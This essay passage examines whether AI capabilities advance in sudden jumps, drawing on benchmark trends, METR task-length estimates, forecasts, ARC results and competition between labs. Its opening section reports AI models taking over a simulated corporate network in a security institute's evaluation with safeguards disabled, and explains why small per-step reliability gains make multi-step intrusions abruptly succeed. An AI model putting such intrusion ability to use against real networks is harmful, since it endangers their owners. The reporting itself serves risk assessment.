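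The change was even sharper in computer security. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks before GPT-6 Astra, had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

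A break-in usually takes many steps, so small gains in reliability at each step can cause a sudden rise in the success rate. If a model has an 85 percent chance of succeeding at each of 30 steps, the whole attack works less than 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it works 74 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it works 97 percent of the time. The observed rise may have involved more than reliability, since the institute had not planted a vulnerability and both successful models did original security research.

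Of the recent results, this one best fits Yudkowsky's description. A dangerous ability went from useless to dependable between two successive products from one company, and a partial success may be no use to an intruder. But there was some warning. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network, about five months before the release of a model that could pass the harder test.

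### What broader measures show

Scores on a single test can rise steeply because of the test's ceiling, its scoring method or the software around the model. An index that combines many tests is less affected, especially if its makers add harder tests as models approach the maximum score on older ones. Epoch AI's capabilities index works this way. Its growth sped up in April 2024, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, but the index showed no sudden jump.

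In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic fitted a similar index to its own models. The trend line had become roughly two to four times as steep, depending on where the analysts placed the bend. For the gains it could trace, Anthropic credited human research rather than research done by AI. If so, progress from human research accelerated considerably, even though competition is supposed to smooth it.

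METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete provide a way to measure the largest breaks from trend. GPT-3.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person about 36 seconds, and a year later GPT-4 had the same chance with five-minute tasks. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, that gain would have taken 21 months, so GPT-4 was about nine months ahead of trend. In February 2026, METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 two months earlier. At one doubling every four months, Opus 4.6 was almost three months ahead.

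The second estimate is very uncertain. METR's 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 ran from 6 to 98 hours, so the model may have been on trend or far above it. METR had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well, and could only put the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A large jump could now happen beyond the range the test can measure.

Forecasts provide another check, because they should miss sudden jumps on contested benchmarks. In the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast for a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On open-ended machine learning tasks, the forecasters expected 1.1, where 1 is the level of human experts, and the result was 1.13. They were somewhat too optimistic about fixing software and too pessimistic about using a computer. They were far off only in cybersecurity contests,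 where they predicted 62 percent and the best model reached 82.

Scores on the broad measures have started rising faster, but no model has come close to being ten years ahead of trend. These measures may also overstate how general the improvement is. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, and had trouble identifying the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's setup that month, but averaged 65 percent of Epoch's standard.

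### Which tests people choose

Benchmark histories may look smoother than AI progress is. Researchers usually want a test on which current models do badly but not hopelessly, since a test that every model fails cannot show which is better. They also publish a result whenever they beat the record, even by a little. Both habits add intermediate scores to a benchmark's history. If an ability has not yet begun to appear, there is probably no good test of it, and a jump in that ability would be missing from benchmark histories.

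Someone can therefore accept the evidence of smooth progress on benchmarks and still expect a jump at the last step to AGI. On this view, the first few key ideas in a technology bring the large gains, and those for AGI may not have been found yet. Gradualists answer that AI is already a mature industry in which thousands of people work on small improvements.

Selection can also have the opposite effect and make steady progress look sudden. The ARC tests consist of puzzles that are easy for people but nearly impossible for current models. A developer who fixes one shared weakness, such as forgetting earlier reasoning, can raise the score on the whole test at once. ARC Prize is developing a successor for early 2027 with tasks that require new ideas, and scores on it will presumably also start low. A series of such tests will keep producing steep rises even if AI improves at a constant rate.

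### Which models people see

Because developers release models at intervals, steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Between March and November, the odds on ARC-AGI-3 doubled about every 24 days on average. If a company improved at exactly that rate but released a model only every six months, its score could rise from 0.5 percent to about 50 percent between one release and the next. Staff who tested versions every week would see gradual improvement.

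Unreleased models have a similar effect. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public in April, and internal models produced most of the autumn's mathematics. Outsiders saw the finished proofs but few of the weaker versions of the models that must have come before. A hidden model could also be a true leap, which outsiders could not distinguish from gradual progress they had not seen. METR's staff at Anthropic found faster progress but no single leap.

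These sudden rises are illusions that a careful observer should correct for when studying how competition affects progress inside laboratories, but governments and anyone else who has to prepare still face progress that arrives in steps.

### How long a lead lasts

On ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, Anthropic and OpenAI took the record from each other four times between June and November. The shortest-lived record stood for 15 days and the longest for less than ten weeks. The leads were large. Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 22 points, and GPT-6 Astra beat Opus 5 by 32. The two companies also announced famous results in mathematics within weeks of each other.

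Google was close behind, though the size of the gap depends on the setup. Its Gemini 4 Argon, from October, scored 49.8 percent on the standard setup, 13 points less than GPT-6 Astra. With each company's preferred setup, Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra 99.9 percent. Companies other than these three were much further behind. In ARC Prize's results from September to November, no model from xAI, DeepSeek, Meta or Thinking Machines reached 11 percent, although several of those models were small and may have run on the standard setup.

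Two models can score about the same on one measure while one leads on another. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on Epoch AI's index, but Fable was 17 points ahead on Epoch's own work. If the tasks that decide who gains power resemble Epoch's work more than its index, one developer may have a lead that the index doesn't show.

People with far less money also caught up on the older ARC-AGI-2 test. Its yearly contest requires programs to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner scored 24 percent at a cost of 20 cents a puzzle. The 2026 winner scored 91 percent. GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 percent on a separate set of similar puzzles in July, about five months before the 2026 results came out.
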